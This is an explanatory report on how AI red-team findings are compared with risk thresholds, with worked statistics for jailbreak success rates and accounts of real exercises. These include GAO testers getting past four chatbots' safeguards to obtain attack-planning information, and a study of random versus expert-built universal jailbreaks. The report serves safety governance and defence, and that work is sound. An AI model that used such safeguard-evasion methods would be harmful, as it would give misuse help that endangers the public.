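# Risk thresholds and accountability for AI red-team findings

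## What is a red-team finding, and why does it need a threshold?

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people, or other AI systems working for them, attack a model to discover harmful capabilities, harmful behaviour or gaps in safeguards. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States. Computer security practitioners adopted the term for people who model an attacker and map a system's weak points. Red teaming entered public policy on AI in 2023, when leading developers promised the White House that they would red-team their models and President Biden's executive order on AI directed federal agencies to write guidelines for doing so.

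Suppose a company has a chat model in limited release and plans to open it to the public. It hires testers to find out whether the model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In 197 of their 200 attempts, the model refuses or produces nothing useful. In the other three, it gives an answer that a biologist on the team judges to be dangerous help. The company must decide whether to release the model as it is, fix it first, or withdraw it.

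Three in 200 is 1.5 per cent, and that figure is compatible with all of these decisions. The right one depends partly on what the three answers contained. If a textbook holds the same information, the model has given little uplift, meaning help beyond what people could already get elsewhere. If the answers filled in the one step at which amateurs usually fail, three are enough to cause concern. The decision also depends on how long a real attacker would keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 53 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53). But the attempts may not be independent. Perhaps the testers spent most of their time on approaches that failed and then found a trick that worked three times running. In that case 1.5 per cent mostly reflects how long the search took, and anyone who learns the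 trick will succeed far more often. Changes in the figure can also mislead. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns that a rise in harmful outputs may only mean that a company has tested more widely or become better at detecting them.

More information would settle some of this, but not how much risk of this kind is acceptable. Somebody has to set that threshold, and should do so before the test. A company that sets it after seeing the result, with a launch date already announced, can always choose one that the model passes.

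A real case from 2026 has the same gap. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information usable in planning an attack, in less than 12 hours of testing on each. GAO agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. Anthropic also questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The tests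 established that the safeguards could fail, but not how much danger the failures added or whether it was too much.

### Findings and the tests that produce them

A finding is a documented result of red teaming that points to a possible harm, with the evidence for it. In the invented case, the finding includes both the "3 out of 200" figure and the record of which version of the model the testers attacked, what they asked, how it responded, and why the biologist thought the responses dangerous. A safeguard is anything the developer puts in place to prevent such harm, such as training that makes the model refuse, a filter on its outputs, or a rule for suspending accounts. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in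 place. Accountability here means that an identifiable person or body must answer for what happens after a finding, and that others can check the answer.

Red teaming differs from benchmarking, in which every model receives the same fixed set of prompts so that observers can rank the results. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes red teaming as the work of testers who write prompts for one particular model and change them as they learn where it is weak. Testers can therefore respond to new kinds of misuse as they appear, but the results of two exercises are hard to compare, even inside the same company. A threshold for red-team results therefore has to specify the testing as well as the number. Staying below a limit of 1 per cent during an afternoon of casual prompting is weaker evidence of safety than staying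 below it during a month of expert effort.

Red teaming also differs from an audit. An auditor checks a system or an organisation against stated requirements and can conclude that it meets them. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* explains that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. Feffer and colleagues cite a concern from older security research that people who mistake a red-team exercise for an audit will share less about possible vulnerabilities. This seems plausible, because staff who expect a pass or a fail have a reason not to mention weaknesses they know about.

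Who does the testing also matters. An internal red team consists of the developer's own staff, while an external team comes from outside, often under a contract with the developer. In the 2023 White House commitments, as reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), companies promised both internal red teaming and a testing regime "drawing on independent domain experts". Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and that an external team willing to recommend it often lacks the power to make it happen. Some outsiders test without an invitation. GAO did so without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Private researchers who try the same can lose their accounts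 or face legal threats, according to Ofcom, because some developers prohibit outside red teaming.

### From finding to disclosure

Ofcom divides a red-team exercise into four steps:

1. Assemble the team and set its objectives.
2. Develop attacks and run them against the model.
3. Analyse the outputs, often by calculating an attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce the specified harm.
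4. Act on the findings, and potentially publish the results.

Only the fourth step, adding safeguards, reduces risk. Ofcom says red teaming is "not in and of itself a mitigation". Yet experts told the regulator that firms can find it hard to add safeguards after a test, and that some may skip the step entirely because they are eager to launch. This is partly because testing comes late. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming inside organisations, describes testing as "the Last Pass" because development is usually complete before the red team starts, so any finding may mean costly rework.

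Ofcom also works through a fictional exercise in which a social media service popular with children wants to add a chatbot and tests it for content that promotes eating disorders. The team runs 10,000 prompts, calculates success rates and finds that the chatbot is especially prone to producing distressing images. It reports the results to senior management, and the service adds filters before launch. Ofcom estimates that the work would take 143 person-days, excluding the fixes, whose cost would vary too much to estimate. Nobody in the example compares the success rates with a limit or tests the chatbot again after the filters are added. Elsewhere in the same paper, Ofcom recommends that evaluators set safety thresholds, meaning a line beyond which a model counts as unsafe for a given harm, and ideally repeat the assessment after adding safety measures. It also advises firms to keep open the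 option of cancelling a release.

If those missing parts are added, going from a finding to a public account of it takes six steps. The developer currently usually controls most of them.

| Step | What happens | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Testers document a possible harm and the evidence for it | Internal red team or hired outsiders; occasionally a government body or independent researchers |
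| Comparison with a threshold | Someone sets the result against a limit fixed in advance | The developer's safety staff, usually against the developer's own limit |
| Judgement | Someone decides whether the residual risk is acceptable | The developer's senior management |
| Remediation | Engineers change the model, add a safeguard or restrict access | The developer |
| Retest | Testers check that the fix works and has broken nothing else | The developer, sometimes with the original testers |
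| Disclosure | Someone tells users, authorities or the public | The developer; the sponsoring body if the test was a government's |

Comparison and judgement are separate steps because a threshold rarely decides a case by itself. Some thresholds limit risk itself, and others limit a model's capabilities or set a standard for its safeguards, so whoever applies one must still work out what the test result means in those terms. In the invented case, three successes in 200 attempts would appear to break a rule that experts may succeed in no more than one attempt in 100. Someone would still have to decide whether 200 attempts are enough to be sure, and whether the three answers gave the kind of help the rule was meant to limit.

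Retesting is easy to do badly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) asks organisations to track findings, rank them by risk, fix them and verify that the fixes create no new problems, and it calls red-teaming without these steps merely performative. After GAO's tests, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that the newer model generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI made this assessment itself and that GAO's report did not independently verify it. Replaying old requests tests a model against known attacks, but attackers can look for new ones. Giving the original investigators time with the new model would have been a harder test.

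Disclosure conflicts with safety to some degree, because a full account of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions. GAO withheld its prompts and methods for this reason. But a developer needs details to fix the problem. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for whatever more it could share so that the company could reproduce the results. Sometimes the report itself is not published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise under the US standards institute NIST, in which around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The results had not been made public when the article appeared.

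In conventional security testing, a red team and its host customarily divide such duties by agreeing beforehand on the scope, the rules and the legal position. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds that AI red teams often lack explicit accountability mechanisms like these and recommends that they borrow them.

### How the demand for accountability arose

In August 2023, more than 2,200 people took part in a White House-supported public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a large annual security conference. They worked in 50-minute slots, with access to eight language models, on 21 set challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. Researchers from the institute Data & Society attended. That October, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, set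 out what such exercises can contribute to accountability.

Friedler and colleagues argue that red teaming works well when everyone can agree that a flaw has been found. In the credit card challenge, for example, the number either appears or it does not. Red teaming works badly for properties such as fairness, because people who disagree about the definition will also disagree about the results. It also cannot certify a system, because it covers only the tests that people ran. Friedler and colleagues wanted developers to combine it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, and to give outsiders access to the systems. Their most demanding recommendation is that developers have the staff, money and governance to deal with problems in place before the exercise begins. An organisation that has done this cannot claim that nobody is responsible for fixing a finding.

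In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues later returned to the subject, drawing on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. They objected that the public can evaluate only systems that companies have already built and has no direct part in shaping those still in development. On that view, a threshold also comes late unless the people exposed to the risk have some say in where it is set.

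Feffer and colleagues examined six documented red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises often had vague purposes. A few had a specific target such as national security, but a general search for "harmful" behaviour was more common, and crowdworkers short of time tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to produce. Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only risks with disputed definitions, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only risks that Feffer and colleagues consider undisputed, such as leaks of private data. For two thirds of this research, people would have to agree on what counts as a failure before they could set a threshold.

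All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders had difficulty telling whether a problem had gone away. These cases are thin evidence about the industry as a whole, because they came from public reports and news stories and all date from 2023 or earlier. In an example cited by Ofcom, OpenAI did limit the release of its Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

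In this survey, Feffer and colleagues argue that to present red teaming, as public documents define it, as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater", a name for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Such claims, they say, reassure regulators without offering them a concrete solution. In every case they studied, red teaming brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they allow that firms may use it effectively in private. But they cannot see most of that private work, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is effective or done for show. As a remedy, they propose a list of questions for every exercise. Before testing starts, the team should state the "threshold of acceptable risk" for the vulnerability it is looking for. Afterwards, it should say who is in charge of the fix, how anyone will evaluate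 whether the fix works, and what the mechanisms of accountability are.

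## What kinds of threshold can a finding be held against?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable without adequate mitigation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the terms, which let a company define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other relevant factors. Companies can therefore hold the same red-team finding to very different tests. The main kinds of threshold are easiest to compare on a single danger, such as a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

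A *risk threshold* is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. For example, a regulator might rule that releasing a model must not add more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model is too risky without further safeguards. OpenAI has one for models that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats (Anterola, Ball et al., *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices could do with the tools available in 2021. The definition doesn't account for how many novices would try or how many people they might kill.

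A *safeguard criterion* is a level of protection that the safeguards must reach in testing. For example, a company might require that no more than one in 200 determined attackers find a working jailbreak. It would set such a criterion only for a model it already thinks could be dangerous without safeguards.

In the earlier example, testers got three dangerous answers in 200 attempts. That finding bears most directly on a safeguard criterion, because it measures how often the safeguards failed. The biologist's opinion of the three answers is also some evidence about capability. To compare the finding with a risk threshold, the company would need to know things a red team cannot learn by attacking the model: how many people want such a weapon, how many of them have a laboratory, and how likely they are to fail anyway.

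### The argument for limits on risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies should nevertheless start from risk. When they wrote, three leading developers had published capability thresholds, but no company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Nobody could say whether the capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one framework describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to any specific risk.

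Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because harm is what society wants to avoid, and a model's capability is only one of its causes. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon and still do little damage, because malicious people cannot get access to it or society has strengthened its defences. A company that ignores this may set its capability threshold needlessly strict. Risk thresholds also have a common unit. A company that states its limits for cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths or dollars can make them equally strict, whereas two capability thresholds may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would make this comparison possible. The threshold adds a commitment made before anyone has seen the estimate.

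The main difficulty is estimating the risk. There have been few AI incidents to learn from, so estimators have to rely on modelling and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare catastrophes and for dangers that nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. Measuring what a model can do is much easier than estimating the risk it poses.

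Fixing a limit in advance stops a company from moving it later, but gives the company more reason to understate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, which should make it harder for any one assessor to bias the overall estimate. They also want regulators to check the results.

Koessler and colleagues propose combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a limit on risk. The company then builds a risk model, a map of the steps that lead from a capability to a harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding about releases. Koessler and colleagues would use thresholds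 on training computation, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

Until estimates improve, they want the risk limit to inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding it might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings large benefits. This is a sensible response to bad data, but it restores much of the discretion that a limit fixed in advance removes, because a company that wants to release a model will find it easy to distrust an estimate that counts against release.

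### How other fields set a tolerable level

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this into one such failure in 114,155 aircraft-years. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

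Regulators have arrived at such figures by looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think that most have copied. This may be why many regulators set the same limit on the risk to one individual, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. They have not agreed on a limit for accidents that kill many people at once, so someone setting a limit for AI cannot simply look up the accepted figure. The acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. For example, the Dutch nuclear rule requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely.

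Between the two British nuclear figures, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes its key case from mining, where the question was whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. In its 1949 judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal ruled that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave the risk alone only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that owners should first subtract their own savings, such as lower costs for replacing equipment, from the cost of a measure. A safety measure that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory, so operators must keep looking for improvements after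 they have met the upper limit.

The British government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* likened ALARP in the nuclear sector to "a ratchet" that sometimes requires ever lower risk even where the benefits are negligible, according to NEI Magazine. The review recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define what level of risk the country will tolerate. In March 2026 ministers promised an independent expert panel on how to interpret the existing framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025: Government Response* (2026). Even in an old industry with explicit numbers, people disagree about how much safety is enough and who should decide.

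### What carries over to AI

The way these fields specify a limit carries over well to AI. Each limit covers certain kinds of harm, over a certain period and area, and how strict it should be depends on that scope. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. Limits also add up across AI developers. If ten companies may each add 0.01 serious incidents a year, together they may add 0.1.

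The period and area that a threshold covers are harder to choose for AI. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's planning but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. An American nuclear regulator can concentrate on the people living within 50 miles of a plant, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may be anywhere.

People already commit cybercrime without AI, so a threshold for AI misuse would usually limit the increase that a model causes, often called its marginal risk. Measuring that increase requires a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different ones. Raman and colleagues warn against comparing each new model with those already on the market, because a company could then approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's biological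 threshold, for example, uses the tools of 2021.

ALARP applies in part. If a filter is cheap and would stop half of all successful attacks, a developer doesn't need an exact risk estimate to see that it should add the filter, even to a model that already meets its threshold. For an expensive safeguard, the developer would have to compare the cost with the harm prevented, and would again need the estimate it does not have.

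Above all, AI lacks accident statistics. Murray and colleagues say there is little data on harm directly linked to the use of AI, which makes it difficult to check a risk model against experience. They name biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least gives an upper bound for the estimates.

Aviation regulators cannot observe a one-in-a-billion failure rate directly either, since that would take a single aircraft more than 100,000 years. Engineers can instead use fault tree analysis, in which they work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, then combine the probabilities of those failures. Many of these probabilities can come from tests and service records. A similar calculation for AI misuse would include how many people want to cause harm and how much a chatbot improves their chances, but there are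 no service records for these. Attackers also adapt, unlike mechanical parts. Someone who fails with one jailbreak can try another and share the one that works.

Benefits are just as uncertain as risks. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used airline revenues to measure benefit when working out how much of it justifies the risk of one death. They doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances.

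### Two ways of coping without statistics

Raman and colleagues, writing for UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data. They accept that risk consists of likelihood and severity, but fear that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes would span a very broad range. They therefore propose cautious thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do.

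For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses their threshold if it is substantially more useful to a malicious person than the internet, the scientific literature and technical manuals. They acknowledge that a well-informed novice may pose little danger if the materials are impossible to get, but they do not count on this protection because nobody can reliably estimate how much it gives.

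Raman and colleagues also ask for a margin of safety. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run and modify it, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert. Some thresholds should apply to the model without its safeguards, because attackers can get around safeguards with jailbreaks or remove them by further training. If an experiment has measured uplift, a cautious developer would compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average.

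This approach doesn't require guessing how many attackers there are, but somebody still has to decide what "substantially" means. Raman and colleagues define it only as more than detectable, and their sample thresholds use letters in place of percentages. A developer could measure a clear uplift and still argue that it was not substantial. The campaign for global AI red lines has the same problem. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it seeks clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone finds unacceptable.

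Murray and colleagues at SaferAI instead estimate the missing quantities. They divide misuse into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They do this first for a world with little or no AI, then for attackers helped by a model with a given score on a capability test. The difference between the two results is the model's uplift. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and a computer simulation combines them into a range for the total.

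*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with AI than without. AI appeared to raise the risk in several ways, by increasing the number of attackers and attempts, the chance of success, and the damage. These results are tentative and rest on expert guesses. If they are roughly right, a red team that measures only how much a model helps one attacker will miss part of the risk.

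### Deriving a safeguard criterion from a risk threshold

An invented example shows how such a calculation can give a red team something to test. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may cause at most 0.01 extra serious incidents a year, or one in a century. Analysts believe that there are 200 malicious actors capable of making use of the model's help. Red-team results suggest that 5 per cent of them would obtain a working bypass of its safeguards. Experts think that the model would then add 1 percentage point to each one's yearly chance of carrying out an attack. The expected number of extra incidents a year is:

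200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1

This is one incident a decade, ten times the limit. The company could make the model less helpful or let fewer people use it. If it prefers to strengthen the safeguards, it can work out the share of actors, *b*, that may get through:

200 × *b* × 0.01 = 0.01, so *b* = 0.005

The safeguard criterion is therefore 0.5 per cent of actors, or one person in a population of 200. Showing that a model meets so low a figure takes many tests, but a red team can at least measure it.

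The criterion counts people, each of whom may make many attempts. If someone tries 50 times, with the same independent chance of success each time, a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through at least once corresponds to a success rate of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt. The 1.5 per cent success rate in the earlier example would be about 150 times too high.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. The table changes one number at a time by a factor of ten.

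| Assumption changed | Safeguard criterion | If 5% of actors get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 10 times too many |
| 20 capable actors instead of 200 | 5% | Just acceptable |
| 2,000 capable actors | 0.05% | 100 times too many |
| Help adds 0.1 percentage points instead of 1 | 5% | Just acceptable |
| Help adds 10 percentage points | 0.05% | 100 times too many |
| Limit of 0.1 incidents a year instead of 0.01 | 5% | Just acceptable |
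| Limit of 0.001 incidents a year | 0.05% | 100 times too many |

The regulator chooses the limit, but the other inputs, the number of actors and the uplift, are facts about the world that nobody knows well. If both guesses are ten times too high, the criterion rises to 50 per cent, and the safeguards hardly matter. If both are ten times too low, it falls to 0.005 per cent, or one actor in 20,000. The measured share of 5 per cent does not affect the criterion, so an error in it would only mislead the company about whether it had met the criterion. If the true share were 0.5 per cent, the model would pass, and if it were 50 per cent, the model would cause an expected one extra incident a year.

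The calculation also assumes that people who find a bypass keep it to themselves. If one of them published a bypass that worked for all 200 actors and nobody closed it for a year, the expected number of extra incidents would be 200 × 0.01 = 2. A 1 per cent yearly chance of this would alone add 0.02 expected incidents, twice the limit. A company that met the 0.5 per cent criterion would still need a way to notice a widely shared jailbreak and stop it quickly.

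### Do such numbers give false precision?

A tenfold error in either guess could reverse the decision, even though a criterion of 0.5 per cent looks like a measurement. A regulator that wrote the criterion into a rule might soon forget where the figure of 200 actors came from. Koessler and colleagues themselves worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the estimate it wants, and that the numbers would make that estimate look more plausible.

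They also give the best reply, which is that companies already make these judgements implicitly every time they release a model. In the example, a company that accepts a 5 per cent bypass share must believe that there are fewer than 200 capable actors, that the model helps them less than the experts think, or that one serious incident a decade is tolerable. A company that states no numbers still holds one of these beliefs, but nobody else can tell which. Murray and colleagues make a related point about learning from mistakes. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas people can compare a predicted tenfold increase with the next year's losses.

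This reply is right that the numbers should be stated, but that does not make the result an exact pass mark. Anterola and colleagues have made the most direct attempt at a calculation of this kind, for cybercrime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. To keep the addition to $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). They call this figure illustrative because most of the inputs are their own guesses.

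Some of their conclusions hold even if the estimates contain large errors. If the true cost of cybercrime is at the bottom of the range, the added cost falls to about $13.6 billion, still far above the limit. Anterola and colleagues also leave out the help AI gives defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel the whole increase in phishing, email fraud and common malware, $18.25 billion would remain. With both corrections, the figure would still be about $3.7 billion. Their judgement on restricted access for vetted customers depends much more on the assumptions. They gave no number for biological weapons because they found too little evidence to support one.

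The $1 billion limit is harder to defend than the estimate. Anterola and colleagues take it from a Californian law, where it refers to damage from a single incident. They compare it with a year's losses from many crimes, most of them small, and acknowledge the mismatch. Their limit would allow existing losses of $500 billion to increase by only 0.2 per cent a year, and a limit that strict needs its own justification.

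The sensible way to use such a calculation is to publish the guesses with their ranges and check which decisions hold across those ranges. In the invented example, letting 5 per cent of actors through is unacceptable on the central guesses and barely acceptable if one of those guesses is ten times too high. A regulator that wanted a margin of safety could set the criterion at 0.05 per cent. A company that objected would have to produce evidence about the number of attackers or the size of the uplift.

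## How can one tell whether a finding crosses a threshold?

In the invented example, the regulator's limit on risk led to a safeguard criterion that at most 0.5 per cent of malicious actors may obtain a working bypass. Nobody can observe that share directly, so testers have to estimate it from the successes and failures they see.

A single success shows that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. If testers succeed once in 200 independent attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. This range is the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95 times in 100. The three successes in 200 in the earlier example put the rate between about 0.3 and 4.3 per cent. Even the low end is some 30 times the 1 in 10,000 that the criterion allows when each attacker tries 50 times. If the attempts were independent,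 the company needs no further testing to tell that it has failed to meet the criterion.

Showing that safeguards pass is much harder than showing that they fail. Safeguards that fail on average once in 100 attempts have about a 13 per cent chance of withstanding 200 attempts in a row (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), so a team that finds nothing may have stopped too early.

### How many failures are enough?

Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, and every attempt fails. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

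(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

If every attempt at an attack fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is about 3 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.3 per cent after 1,000, and it never reaches zero.

For this criterion, one trial means one tester who tries as hard and as long as a real attacker would. Setting 3/*n* equal to 0.005 gives *n* = 600, and all 600 testers would have to fail. If one succeeded, the company would need about 950 testers in total to support the same claim, and if two succeeded, about 1,260. It would have to plan for these larger totals in advance, because recruiting testers until the figures come out right would give it extra chances to pass. Good safeguards can also fail the test by bad luck. If only 0.1 per cent of actors could get through, a fifth of what the criterion allows, there would still be a 45 per cent chance that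 at least one of the 600 testers succeeded.

The company could count attempts instead. If each actor makes 100 independent attempts, the chance per attempt must satisfy:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.005, so *p* ≈ 0.00005

That is 1 in 20,000, and showing it takes about 60,000 failed attempts (3 ÷ 0.00005). The workload is the same as before, since 600 people making 100 attempts each also make 60,000. The advantage of counting attempts is that software can make them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Converting that effort into a share of attackers requires knowing how the automated search compares with what attackers do.

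Expert red teaming by hand is at the other extreme. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (before February 2025) that its red teams usually tested each scenario only once. By the formula above, one failed attempt gives an upper bound of 95 per cent. UK AISI valued these tests for their depth of insight, and a single expert session can reveal a danger, but it cannot show that a rate is low.

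### Attackers do not search at random

These bounds are only illustrative, because they assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers adapt, share what works and target the weakest point.

Testers can greatly underestimate a model's weakness if they choose jailbreaks at random. In a July 2026 experiment for the research group FAR.AI, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested several models with jailbreaks built from mostly public techniques. They built 1,000 by combining techniques at random and 500 with guidance from experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks (about 6 per cent) were universal, compared with 385 of the expert-guided ones (77 per cent). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro,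 the figures were 18 (about 2 per cent) and 231 (about 46 per cent). The experts did better because they concentrated on the few techniques that worked, not because they discovered new kinds of weakness.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The random search puts an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the share of technique combinations that work. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 working ones could still exist, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. They say the result does not guarantee security, and they report it as the minimum that an attacker following their procedure would probably have to spend. Reporting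 that minimum is more useful than reporting only that no jailbreak was found.

Human testers are not independent of one another either. If all 600 learned from the same public sources, they may all miss the same trick, and their 600 failures are then only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. The figures of 600 and 60,000 therefore indicate the scale of evidence a strict criterion requires, rather than pass marks.

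Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to learn more from each tester. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In theirs, the developer measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, so a success by a tester is a data point and does not automatically mean failure. The procedure runs as follows:

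1. Experts on the danger in question write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to it.
2. Each red teamer tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many succeed as the hours go by.
3. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards that it tests separately. For example, a tester whose account the system would have banned carries on, but with extra time added to the score.
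4. The developer estimates the risk without the model, from how long an attack takes and how much time novices are willing to spend on one.
5. It repeats the estimate for novices who have the model but must first spend time evading its safeguards. The difference between the two estimates is the added risk, which it compares with the threshold.

Time matters in this calculation because some people give up. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the model's help saves, most novices gain nothing from trying.

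The result is valid only if the testers are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and have comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed. The requests must also represent what real attackers would ask, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product. The method relies on expert judgement to estimate how much time people will spend on an attack, so it shares the weakness of the risk calculation that produced the 0.5 per cent criterion.

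To account for attackers adapting, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep looking for weaknesses after release, drawing on social media and black markets as attackers would. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead, or however far ahead it needs to respond in time, and tightens the safeguards or restricts access before the forecast reaches the threshold. Testing before release cannot replace this, because some of the methods that attackers will use do not exist yet.

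### What to settle before the test

UK AISI aimed to "clearly define in advance" which evaluation results would count as above a threshold. That means setting both the threshold's value and the testers' choices that can move a result across it.

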